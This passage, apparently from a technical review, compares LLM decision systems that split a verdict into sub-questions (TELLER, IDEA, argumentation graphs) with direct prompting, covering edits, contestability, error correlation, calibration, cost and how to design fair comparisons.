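In their other test, Liu and colleagues targeted a specific condition in TELLER's rule for entertainment news. The condition counted adequate background information as evidence against a story being true. They removed it by setting its weight to zero, but accuracy on the test stories hardly improved.

One reason may be that the published rule offers three other ways for a story to count as true. Removing the background condition therefore matters only when those all fail and the background is also found inadequate, which means the LLM must judge the story false, not judge it true, and find an improper intention.

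The odd rule also partly made up for the LLM's mistaken answers about the background of real stories. Reversing the condition would have made the rule more sensible, but it would have counted those mistaken answers against real stories. An editor who sees a strange learned rule should therefore check the answers behind it before changing it. If the answers are wrong, it is better to reword the question and retrain the module.

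### Excluding a factor from IDEA

A bank may want to stop a consideration from affecting its decisions at all. In IDEA, an editor can set the factor's weight to zero and delete its interactions. He and colleagues compared this with telling an LLM in the prompt to ignore the factor. They switched the factor between its two values, held the other factors constant, and measured how much the probability changed with and without the exclusion:

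reduction = 1 − (average change with exclusion / average change without it)

IDEA reduced the factor's influence by 100%. Three kinds of prompting with three sizes of Qwen-3 reduced it by 6% to 43%. The largest model did no better overall than the smaller ones, with reductions of 6%, 18% and 41%.

IDEA was certain to score 100% in this experiment, because changing a factor can't affect the output of a formula that no longer contains it. The prompting results were not guaranteed in this way, and they show that these models follow instructions to ignore a factor poorly. Stronger models may do better, but He and colleagues report no exclusion test for GPT-5.2, which they used elsewhere in the paper.

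A fairer comparison would delete the fact from the text before prompting the LLM. If two applications differed only in that fact, the LLM would then receive identical text, so the fact could not influence the result either. Deleting the fact is harder when it is spread across a long document, but it requires no decision module.

Setting a factor's weight to zero also has the side effect of treating everyone as if they had the unfavourable value, because an unfavourable factor adds nothing to the sum. The small loan model has an intercept of −1, a weight of 2 for stable employment and a weight of 1 for good collateral. Excluding collateral lowers the approval probability of an applicant with both from 88% to 73% and does not change the probability for applicants without good collateral. Raising the intercept by 0.5 as well would keep the average log-odds the same and split the change between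 the two groups.

### How an excluded factor can still affect the verdict

The experiment held all other factors constant, but in real use the LLM has to infer them from the application. Suppose the bank excludes collateral from the small model and leaves the intercept at −1. The approval probability is then 73% with a stable job and 27% without one. Suppose also that two applicants differ only in their collateral, and neither application mentions a job. IDEA still gives the LLM the whole application, including the collateral, and has it complete each case 50 times.

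| | Good collateral | No collateral |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with a stable job | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Calculation | 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27% | 0.4 × 73% + 0.6 × 27% |
| Probability of approval | 64% | 45% |

Collateral has a weight of zero but still determines which applicant gets above 50%. These counts are invented, and nobody has measured the size of the effect in practice. The effect can also occur when the application does mention a job, if the applicant's owning a house makes the LLM more likely to label the job stable.

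The experiment could not have detected this, because switching one factor in the formula while fixing the rest shows only that factor's direct effect. To find the total effect, researchers would have to change the collateral in the text of the application and rerun the whole system, including the LLM's answers.

Deleting the excluded fact from the text the LLM reads would block this route, but related facts would remain. A postcode or a gap in employment can reveal something about an applicant's ethnicity or sex even if the application states neither. He and colleagues inspected the factors for 300 cases, found none that were spurious or biased, and call this a limited audit. They add that people can remove any biased factor, which guarantees that the factor has zero effect. This guarantee covers only the removed factor's place in the formula, not a fair-sounding factor, such as stable employment,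 that carries some of the same information.

### Changing how much a factor counts

IDEA lets an editor keep a factor but change its importance, for example by requiring that its average marginal effect be three times another factor's. A solver then finds new weights that meet this requirement, keep the average log-odds the same, and change the other factors' effects as little as possible.

In tests with target ratios from 1 to 5, IDEA matched every target exactly, as expected, because the solver enforces the ratio. With written instructions, the relative error was 63% to 95%. For a target of 3, an error of 80% means an actual ratio of 0.6 or 5.4.

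In the small loan model, setting both weights to 1.5 would make collateral count as much as employment. The approval probability would fall from 73% to 62% for someone with only a stable job and rise from 50% to 62% for someone with only collateral. But setting both weights to zero and raising the intercept to 0.5 would also make the two effects equal and leave the average log-odds unchanged. The solver's published goal only preserves the effects of the other factors, so it allows this solution. A solver that starts from the existing weights will probably stay close to them, but an editor should check the size of both effects as well as their ratio.

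### Do expert edits help?

In a small study by He and colleagues, three domain experts ranked the factors in 50 sets by importance without seeing IDEA's weights. Their combined ranking agreed well with the one based on IDEA's average marginal effects (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

In the second part, experts examined 100 cases that IDEA got wrong. They flagged 18% of the factors as needing changes, then set weights to zero or added factors. These edits corrected 38 of the 100 verdicts. Equivalent feedback, given to chain of thought as written instructions on the same cases, corrected 12.

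This is the most direct evidence that editing a decision module works better than explaining the problem to an LLM. But every case had two possible outcomes and IDEA's verdict was wrong, so any edit that reversed the verdict counted as a correction. The study didn't compare these edits with random ones. It also left out cases where IDEA's verdict was right, so it doesn't show how many correct verdicts the same edits would have reversed.

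That number matters if an edit stays in place. At IDEA's best average accuracy of 78.6%, 214 of 1,000 verdicts would be wrong. Correcting 38% of those would fix about 81, but spoiling slightly more than 10% of the 786 right verdicts would cancel that gain. The edits to bird concepts, which used correct labels, spoiled almost that share.

### Contesting an argument graph

Freedman and colleagues define contestability mathematically and prove that DF-QuAD has two properties. Both concern whether an argument ultimately helps or harms the claim. An argument helps if there is an even number of attacks on the path from it to the claim, so an attacker of an attacker helps. The properties are:

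- **Base score contestability.** Raising the base score of a helping argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a harming argument never increases it.
- **Argument relation contestability.** Adding a helping argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a harming argument never increases it.

These properties guarantee that a change won't backfire, as an instruction in a prompt might. They don't guarantee that the strength will move, because once one supporter has a strength of 1, adding more has no effect. Freedman and colleagues also give stricter versions, in which the strength always moves, and attribute them to the quadratic energy rule. Under that rule, there are still exceptions at the ends of the scale. For example, a claim with a base score of 0 stays at 0 as long as its attackers outweigh its supporters.

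Correcting an argument's score may change the claim's strength without changing the verdict. In one of the paper's examples, the system wrongly classified a claim as false. A user found faulty reasoning in the attacking argument and lowered its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the verdict to true. Whether such a correction changes the verdict depends on the other scores. The table shows the effect of the same correction on a neutral claim with one supporting argument, for two possible strengths of that argument.

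| Supporter | Attacker at 0.9 | Attacker at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 (false) | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60 (true) |
| 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 (false) | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 (false) |

The correction raises the claim's strength by 0.20 in both rows but changes the verdict only in the first. With the weaker supporter, the user would have to lower the attacker below 0.4 or add another supporting argument to change the verdict.

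Some kinds of edit can't produce every verdict. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) studies graphs whose links have weights from 0 to 1, which multiply the strength that an argument passes on. It proves that changing these weights can give a claim any strength between a minimum and a maximum, and none outside that range. The claim reaches its maximum when every support link has weight 1 and every attack link has weight 0. For example, a claim with a base score of 0.9 and one attacker of strength 0.4 can't fall below 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.54 under DF-QuAD, so no choice of link weights makes it false.

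In the paper's own example, changing the link weights alone doesn't seem to be enough to give the user the rating they want. A film has a rating of 0.827, and the user wants 0.3. Only three arguments bear directly on the rating, with strengths of 0.168, 0.125 and 0.020. The example uses the rule that adds strengths to the log-odds, so changing the link weights can lower the log-odds by at most 0.313, which brings the rating down to about 0.78. To get 0.3, the user would have to change the film's base score or add strong new criticisms.

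Yin and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds link weights that give a claim a desired strength. It measures how much each link affects the claim, adjusts all the weights slightly to move the claim's strength toward the target, and repeats. On randomly generated graphs with 10 to 100 arguments, it always reached the target, which was the midpoint of the possible range. The algorithm could help a user who knows what the verdict should be but not which weight is wrong, but it could equally help someone who wants a particular verdict and needs weights that appear to justify it.

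### Who may edit

The contestability properties hold whether or not an edit is justified. If loan applicants could add arguments to their own case, several moderate arguments could outweigh a strong objection. Systems therefore need limits on who can change what, and the papers say little about this. Liu et al. think fact-checking experts should adjust TELLER's questions, though in their experiment an LLM proposed the questions and the researchers selected them. He et al. intend domain experts to check IDEA's weights against an institution's values and legal requirements.

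One sensible way to decide who can make a change is by how many cases it affects. An applicant is often the best source on a fact such as whether she is a student, and she can support a correction with evidence. A caseworker can check that evidence and change the answer without affecting anyone else. Changing the income limit or the weight of collateral is a policy decision, so the people responsible for the policy should make it.

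Shared edits also need testing on more than the case that prompted them. Before an edit takes effect, the institution could run earlier cases through the old and new versions and list every verdict that changes, in either direction. This takes little compute with a decision module, because the LLM's answers are already stored unless the edit adds or rewords a question. An editor can reverse an edit in IDEA by restoring the old weights, but that doesn't undo the decisions the bank made in the meantime.

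## Whether the separation makes verdicts more accurate

Splitting a decision into smaller questions can make verdicts more or less accurate, depending on how the decision module combines the answers. Suppose the answering model gets each of five questions right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, so that a mistake on one question doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. It then gets all five right in only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of cases. But suppose the five questions all concern the same point, the LLM gets each one right only 70% of the time, and the module follows the majority. The probability that the majority is right is

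10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The verdict is therefore right 84% of the time, more often than any single answer.

### From wrong answers to wrong verdicts

A rule that joins five conditions with "and" is more likely to refuse an eligible person than to accept an ineligible one. If each answer is 90% reliable, someone who meets all five conditions for a benefit has a 41% chance of being wrongly refused. Someone who fails exactly one condition gets the benefit only if the LLM misreads that condition and reads the other four correctly, which happens in 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 7% of cases.

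The rule for the singer's story, false = ¬accurate ∨ (¬adequate ∧ improper), is more tolerant of mistakes, because many single wrong answers don't change the verdict. If three independent answers are each 90% reliable, all three are right 73% of the time, but the verdict is right between 82% and 98% of the time, depending on the story.

These figures assume independent errors, but the same LLM reads the same text for every question, so one misreading can make several answers wrong. Suppose the LLM gets each question right only 10% of the time in the 20% of cases that mislead it, and 85% of the time in the rest. Each answer is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of five is now right only 78% of the time. More questions would hardly help, because the majority would still be wrong in almost every misleading case.

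When the rule needs every answer to be right, shared errors do less harm than independent ones. If five answers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right in 59% of cases. If the five are always all right or all wrong together, that rises to 90%.

Even different models make many of the same mistakes. Ng and colleagues took a majority vote among three small open models on three collections of true-or-false claims. The last column of the table below uses each model's accuracy to calculate what the vote would have scored if the models' errors had been independent.

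| Claims | Best single model | Majority vote | Vote with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 71.0% | 72.4% | 77.1% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 65.2% | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| Medical exams | 60.2% | 57.0% | 60.9% |

The vote fell short of the calculated figure every time and beat the best single model only once. One model answering several questions about the same text probably repeats its mistakes even more.

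### TELLER and the value of labelled examples

In 2024, Liu and colleagues compared TELLER with direct prompting of the same LLMs, which newer models have since replaced. When the only labels were true and false, TELLER was about 7 percentage points more accurate on average. The two largest gains, 29.8 points on COVID-19 news and 21.9 on entertainment news, both came from Llama 2 (13B). Without those two, the average gain is about 6 points.

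TELLER's decision module was trained on labelled news, including 10,202 statements from LIAR and 6,299 COVID-19 items, while direct prompting used no labels. This difference matters because an LLM may have plenty of information about a story and still choose one label too often. On COVID-19 news, direct prompting was 81.8% accurate with Llama 2 (7B) but only 57.5% accurate with the larger 13B model. The larger model is unlikely to have so much less information, so choosing one label too often is a more plausible explanation.

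Labelled examples can correct such a lean without any logical rules. Direct prompting asks whether the message is true and whether it is false, then picks the label with the higher score. The training stories could be used to fit a better cut-off between those two scores. Two of TELLER's eight questions ask almost the same things, so its module could learn such a correction too. Liu and colleagues' comparisons don't show how much of the gain a fitted cut-off alone would have produced.

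GPT-3.5-turbo's prompt included some labelled examples. The table shows its accuracy on LIAR, in percent, with evidence that human fact-checkers gathered. The second column uses LIAR's original six labels, which range from "true" to "pants on fire".

| Method with GPT-3.5-turbo | Two labels | Six labels |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 76.27 | 26.20 |
| Direct prompting with labelled examples | 81.02 | 46.81 |
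| Chain of thought with worked examples | 74.48 | 45.63 |
| TELLER's questions and answers as worked examples, no module | 61.67 | 20.54 |
| TELLER | 79.15 | 31.94 |

With two labels, prompting with a few examples did slightly better than TELLER, but the difference is about 24 of 1,271 statements and could be chance. With six labels, prompting with examples was almost 15 points better. TELLER's best result with two labels, 82.5% with Llama 2 (13B), was higher than any GPT-3.5-turbo result, but TELLER reached only 38.1% with six labels.

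The most informative row about the separation is the one without a module, where GPT-3.5-turbo worked through TELLER's questions and then gave its own verdict. It did much worse than with direct prompting, so the questions helped only when a trained module combined the answers. But the module learned from thousands of labels and the prompt had only a handful, so this comparison still can't separate the benefit of the module from that of the labels.

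### Other ways to use the labels

A team with thousands of labelled stories could also train a small language model on them directly. Liu and colleagues tried this with BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, beat TELLER's best result on three of four collections:

| News | RoBERTa | TELLER's best result | RoBERTa, new domain | TELLER's best result, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
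| COVID-19 | 97.1% | 87.8% | 64.6% | 85.1% |
| Politics (PolitiFact) | 89.0% | 83.8% | 52.2% | 83.1% |
| Entertainment | 82.7% | 75.9% | 47.5% | 70.9% |
| Politics (LIAR, no evidence) | 64.6% | 67.7% | – | – |

In the new-domain tests, both systems trained on two of the first three collections and classified stories from the remaining one. RoBERTa's accuracy fell sharply, while TELLER's hardly changed. This is an advantage for an organisation that can't label stories on every new subject.

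Most of that advantage seems to come from the LLM. Direct prompting uses no training stories, so a change of subject doesn't affect it in the same way. Llama 2 (7B) with direct prompting scored 81.8% on COVID-19 news and 77.2% on PolitiFact, far above RoBERTa's results in the new-domain tests. TELLER was still more accurate than direct prompting in 11 of 12 new-domain tests, with an average gain of 7 points.

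The LLMs' training data may also have included text about some of these events, or even the test stories. Liu and colleagues checked Llama 2 (7B) with a statistical test for memorised data and found no sign of memorisation on any collection, but they acknowledge that such tests can be unreliable.

Training the module mattered more than its logical form. Liu and colleagues replaced the logic layer with three standard alternatives: a decision tree, a small neural network and naive Bayes, which weighs each answer separately and multiplies the results. The averages below cover 15 combinations of LLM and collection for familiar news and 12 for new domains.

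| Decision module | Familiar kind of news | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Logic layer (TELLER) | 76.1% | 74.5% |
| Decision tree | 76.5% | 67.2% |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9% | 73.1% |
| Small neural network | 77.0% | 72.3% |
| No module (direct prompting) | 67.4% | 67.4% |

On familiar news, all four modules beat direct prompting by 7 to 10 points and differed from one another by about 2. On new domains, the decision tree lost all of its advantage, probably because it had fitted details of the training subjects. The logic layer did best there, but its lead over naive Bayes comes from one result, Llama 2 (7B) on PolitiFact, where it scored 83.1% and naive Bayes scored 67.7%. Without that result, the two are almost exactly equal.

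PolitiFact has only 136 test articles, so one article changes accuracy by 0.74 points. An accuracy of 80% on this test set has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. TELLER's gain over direct prompting with Llama 2 (13B) was 1.47 points, or two articles.

### Arguments without extra training

The original argumentative LLMs allow a comparison without this imbalance in labels, because no part of them was trained for the task. Freedman and colleagues compared their verdicts with those the same LLMs gave directly. The table shows the average over 22 combinations of model and dataset, and the results for the strongest model, GPT-4o, on 500 medical claims.

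| Method | Average accuracy | GPT-4o, medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 67.3% | 85% |
| Chain of thought | 68.9% | 85% |
| LLM's own starting score, two arguments | 66.7% | 83% |
| LLM's own starting score, six arguments | 66.0% | 80% |
| Neutral starting score, two arguments | 61.0% | 74% |
| Neutral starting score, six arguments | 62.2% | 76% |

When the arguments alone decided the verdict, accuracy fell by about 6 points on average and by 11 for GPT-4o. Adding more arguments recovered little of this loss. Using the LLM's starting score recovered most of it, but the arguments contributed almost nothing to that recovery.

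The exception was the collection of common misconceptions, where the version with the LLM's own starting score and two arguments beat direct prompting and chain of thought for three of seven models. With Mixtral, a mid-sized open model, this version scored 81%, against 77% for direct prompting. Writing out the case against a popular but false belief may make a model more likely to label it false. But gains of a few points on 500 claims are weak evidence, especially when they appear for only some models.

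Ng and colleagues also got their best results by combining several models' arguments with a verdict from a stronger model. When GPT-4o mini scored both the claim and the arguments, their system reached 83.7% accuracy on misconceptions, compared with 80.2% for GPT-4o mini alone. On medical claims, the system did worse than GPT-4o mini alone, at 73.3% compared with 76.0%. They suggest that the smaller models, which wrote the arguments, know less about medicine. A strong model can therefore lose accuracy by taking weaker models' arguments into account.

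### Arguments with training

The experiments on the later system with three verdicts compare arguments and direct prompting more fairly. Freedman and colleagues trained both versions of Qwen3-8B on claims from the same set of 1,000, labelled true, false or uncertain. They then tested both versions on a balanced set of 750 claims and on 1,746 real-world claims from the fact-checking collection AVeriTeC.

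A system that always answered "false" would be right on about 68% of the AVeriTeC claims. Freedman and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct verdicts across the three labels. The same system would score 33.3% on this measure.

| System, all using Qwen3-8B | Balanced set (accuracy) | AVeriTeC (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting, no training | 63.5% | 45.4% |
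| Direct verdicts, trained on labelled claims | 65.9% | 44.6% |
| Direct verdicts, reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Arguments, no training | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Arguments, scorer trained on GPT-5's arguments | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments, scorer trained on Qwen3-8B's arguments with extra goals | 59.0% | 47.1% |

With an untrained scorer, the argumentative systems again scored about 5 points lower than the direct ones. Training the scorer removed this disadvantage. The best argumentative system then led by 1.8 points on the balanced set, and the best direct system led by 1.4 points on AVeriTeC. Both differences are well within the margins of error, about 3 points either way for each result.

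Two different argumentative systems produced those best results. The one trained on GPT-5's arguments is the fairer one to compare with the direct systems, because it had also done best on a separate validation set. On both tests, it beat the direct system trained on labelled claims. But unlike the direct systems, it learned from a much stronger model.

The balanced set may also be easier than it looks. Its true and false claims come from one collection and its uncertain claims from another that covers controversial topics, so a system could do well by recognising controversial topics without weighing the evidence for each claim. AVeriTeC better reflects real use, and every system's balanced accuracy on it was below 50%.

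### IDEA against its own model and a stronger one

The strongest result for separation comes from IDEA (He et al.), which reports an average accuracy of 78.6% with Qwen-3-32B, compared with 73.2% for direct prompting of the same model. Unlike TELLER, IDEA used no labelled cases. It also scored slightly higher than chain-of-thought prompting of GPT-5.2, a larger commercial model.

| Dataset | Direct prompting, Qwen-3-32B | IDEA, Qwen-3-32B | Chain of thought, GPT-5.2 |
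|---|---|---|---|
| Stock movements | 58.8% | 69.3% | 67.8% |
| German Credit | 63.0% | 68.9% | 68.2% |
| Common sense | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| Planning | 81.1% | 84.5% | 82.9% |
| Timing of events | 70.3% | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| Average | 73.2% | 78.6% | 77.9% |

IDEA added much less with smaller models, only 0.2 points with Qwen-3-4B and 1.5 with Qwen-3-8B. The benefit may grow with the model's ability, since a larger model reads factors more accurately. But three model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and He and colleagues didn't run IDEA on GPT-5.2, a stronger model.

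The comparison with GPT-5.2 also depends on the prompt. All three Qwen models did worse with chain of thought than when asked for a probability several times, by 5.5 points for Qwen-3-32B. GPT-5.2 was tested only with chain of thought. If chain of thought also hurt GPT-5.2, a simpler prompt might have put it ahead of IDEA.

Stock movements account for almost 40% of the total gain over direct prompting, and the average gain on the other datasets is 4 points. On stock movements, the method did worse than direct prompting when any one of three parts was removed. Accuracy dropped sharply without interactions or without fitted numbers for the verbal probabilities, and it fell to 55.3% without the sampling of missing factors. It is unclear why every part would be essential on this dataset when they matter less on the others.

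In the standard German Credit dataset, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, so always answering "good" would be right 70% of the time, more often than IDEA or GPT-5.2. He and colleagues don't report the proportions in their test, which may have been more balanced. If they used all 1,000 applicants, no system in the table did better than always answering "good". Balanced accuracy would have shown whether IDEA can tell good risks from bad ones.

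Two of the other datasets, the common-sense and planning questions, have partly artificial labels. GPT-4 wrote each condition to support a particular outcome, and that outcome is usually the correct verdict. Such a case often contains one clear consideration, which suits a system that looks for named factors, whereas a real loan application contains many considerations that support different decisions.

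### What IDEA's calibration test measures

He and colleagues say that IDEA gives calibrated probabilities, but their test doesn't compare its probabilities with how often the outcomes happen. They used 500 pairs of common-sense cases in which both conditions favour the same outcome, and checked whether IDEA's probabilities matched people's judgements of which condition supports it more strongly, or whether the two are equally strong.

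On this task, IDEA's macro-F1 with Qwen-3-32B was 0.693, compared with 0.387 for direct prompting and 0.481 when the LLM compared the two conditions side by side. With the smallest model, side-by-side comparison scored slightly higher than IDEA (0.522 against 0.504).

A system can rank cases correctly even when its probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose it gives three groups of applicants a 51%, 52% and 53% chance of approval, and banks actually approve 60%, 75% and 90% of them. The system ranks the groups correctly but understates their chances by 9, 23 and 37 percentage points. Testing calibration would require grouping cases by predicted probability and comparing each group's predicted probability with its actual outcomes.

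The test may also penalise models more for giving coarse percentages than for judging poorly. If a model answers "90%" for two conditions of different strength, the test counts the tie as an error. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.286, below the 0.333 expected from random guesses, although it got 88.7% of the common-sense verdicts right. Fine distinctions between probabilities help a lender rank applicants, but they matter less if the lender only has to approve or reject each one.

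### What the extra accuracy costs

Separated systems usually need several queries for each verdict. TELLER needs at least eight, one for each question, though each reply is a single word. Let N be the number of questions, L the length of the input and M the length of a chain of thought, both in tokens (the pieces of text an LLM processes). If reading a token costs r and writing one costs w, then Liu and colleagues' comparison gives

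cost of TELLER / cost of chain of thought = N(Lr + w) / (Lr + Mw)

For example, if TELLER uses eight questions to judge a 500-token article, and writing a token costs four times as much as reading one, TELLER costs eight times as much as a direct one-word verdict and 2.4 times as much as a 300-token chain of thought. A chain of thought would have to be almost 900 tokens long to cost as much as TELLER.

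This calculation assumes that the LLM can answer each question immediately. If a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before each yes or no, eight questions require eight chains, and TELLER no longer reduces the number of tokens written.

TELLER can still be fast, because its questions don't depend on one another and the model can answer them at the same time. Liu and colleagues estimate that it would take about a hundredth as long as a 100-token chain of thought. The estimate leaves out the earlier step in which GPT-3.5-turbo lists the claims to check.

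IDEA takes longer than direct prompting, mainly because it completes each case 50 times. Reducing this to 20 completions cut the time per case on Qwen-3-8B from 18.4 to 8.2 seconds and lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 72.4%. Direct prompting scored 71.7%, so IDEA with 20 completions was 0.7 points more accurate but took about ten times as long.

Setup takes about 84 queries, which adds little per loan if a bank uses one set of factors for thousands of loans, but more per case if the decision rarely recurs. The planning dataset has 1,178 cases across 279 scenarios, or about four cases per scenario. If each scenario needs its own factors, setup adds around 20 queries per case.

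In Ng and colleagues' system, scoring uses most of the tokens. With two models writing arguments, GPT-4o mini read between 3,600 and 4,100 tokens per claim. Adding a second layer of arguments raised this to between 11,800 and 13,100 tokens, for an average gain of 0.9 points. Ng and colleagues estimate that scoring several arguments in one query would reduce the number of tokens read by about 70%, perhaps with a small loss of accuracy.

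### What a fair comparison needs

These experiments mostly compare a complete separated system with a simple prompt. The two differ in their questions and computing budget, and sometimes in the labels they can use, as well as in how they reach the verdict. An experiment could separate these effects by running one LLM on the same cases and evidence in four ways:

1. **Direct verdict.** The LLM gives the verdict many times, using as much computing as the separated system, and the majority decides.
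2. **Direct verdict with labels.** The system also uses every labelled case available to the decision module, to fit a cut-off or train the LLM.
3. **Questions without a module.** The LLM answers the smaller questions, then reads its answers and gives an overall verdict.
4. **Questions with a module.** A fixed or trained module computes the verdict from the same answers.

The difference between the last two would show whether fixed rules combine answers better than the LLM's overall judgement. If the module learned from labels, the LLM should also get those labels when it gives its overall verdict. TELLER's results include this comparison, but it is unequal because only the module had thousands of labels. The tests of a solver on hearsay, scientific texts and clinical trials are closer to an equal comparison, but much of the solver's advantage there came from a rule with only one real condition.

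Comparing methods at an equal computing budget matters most for IDEA, which used 56 queries with six factors, while direct prompting used three samples per case. Extra samples might not help direct prompting much, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but that would need to be tested.

The answering models should also include current ones. These four systems use models ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-4o and Qwen-3-32B, and much stronger models are now available. Liu and colleagues expect TELLER to improve as LLMs do. Its accuracy may improve, but its advantage over direct prompting may not, because direct prompting will improve as well. On COVID-19 news, TELLER gained 29.8 points over direct prompting when direct prompting scored 57.5%, but 1.9 points when direct prompting scored 81.8%.

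Finally, the tests need enough cases to detect the small differences that these systems usually show. Suppose two systems give different verdicts on 10% of cases, and one is really 2 percentage points more accurate. A test needs about 2,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The tests on medical claims and PolitiFact are far smaller.
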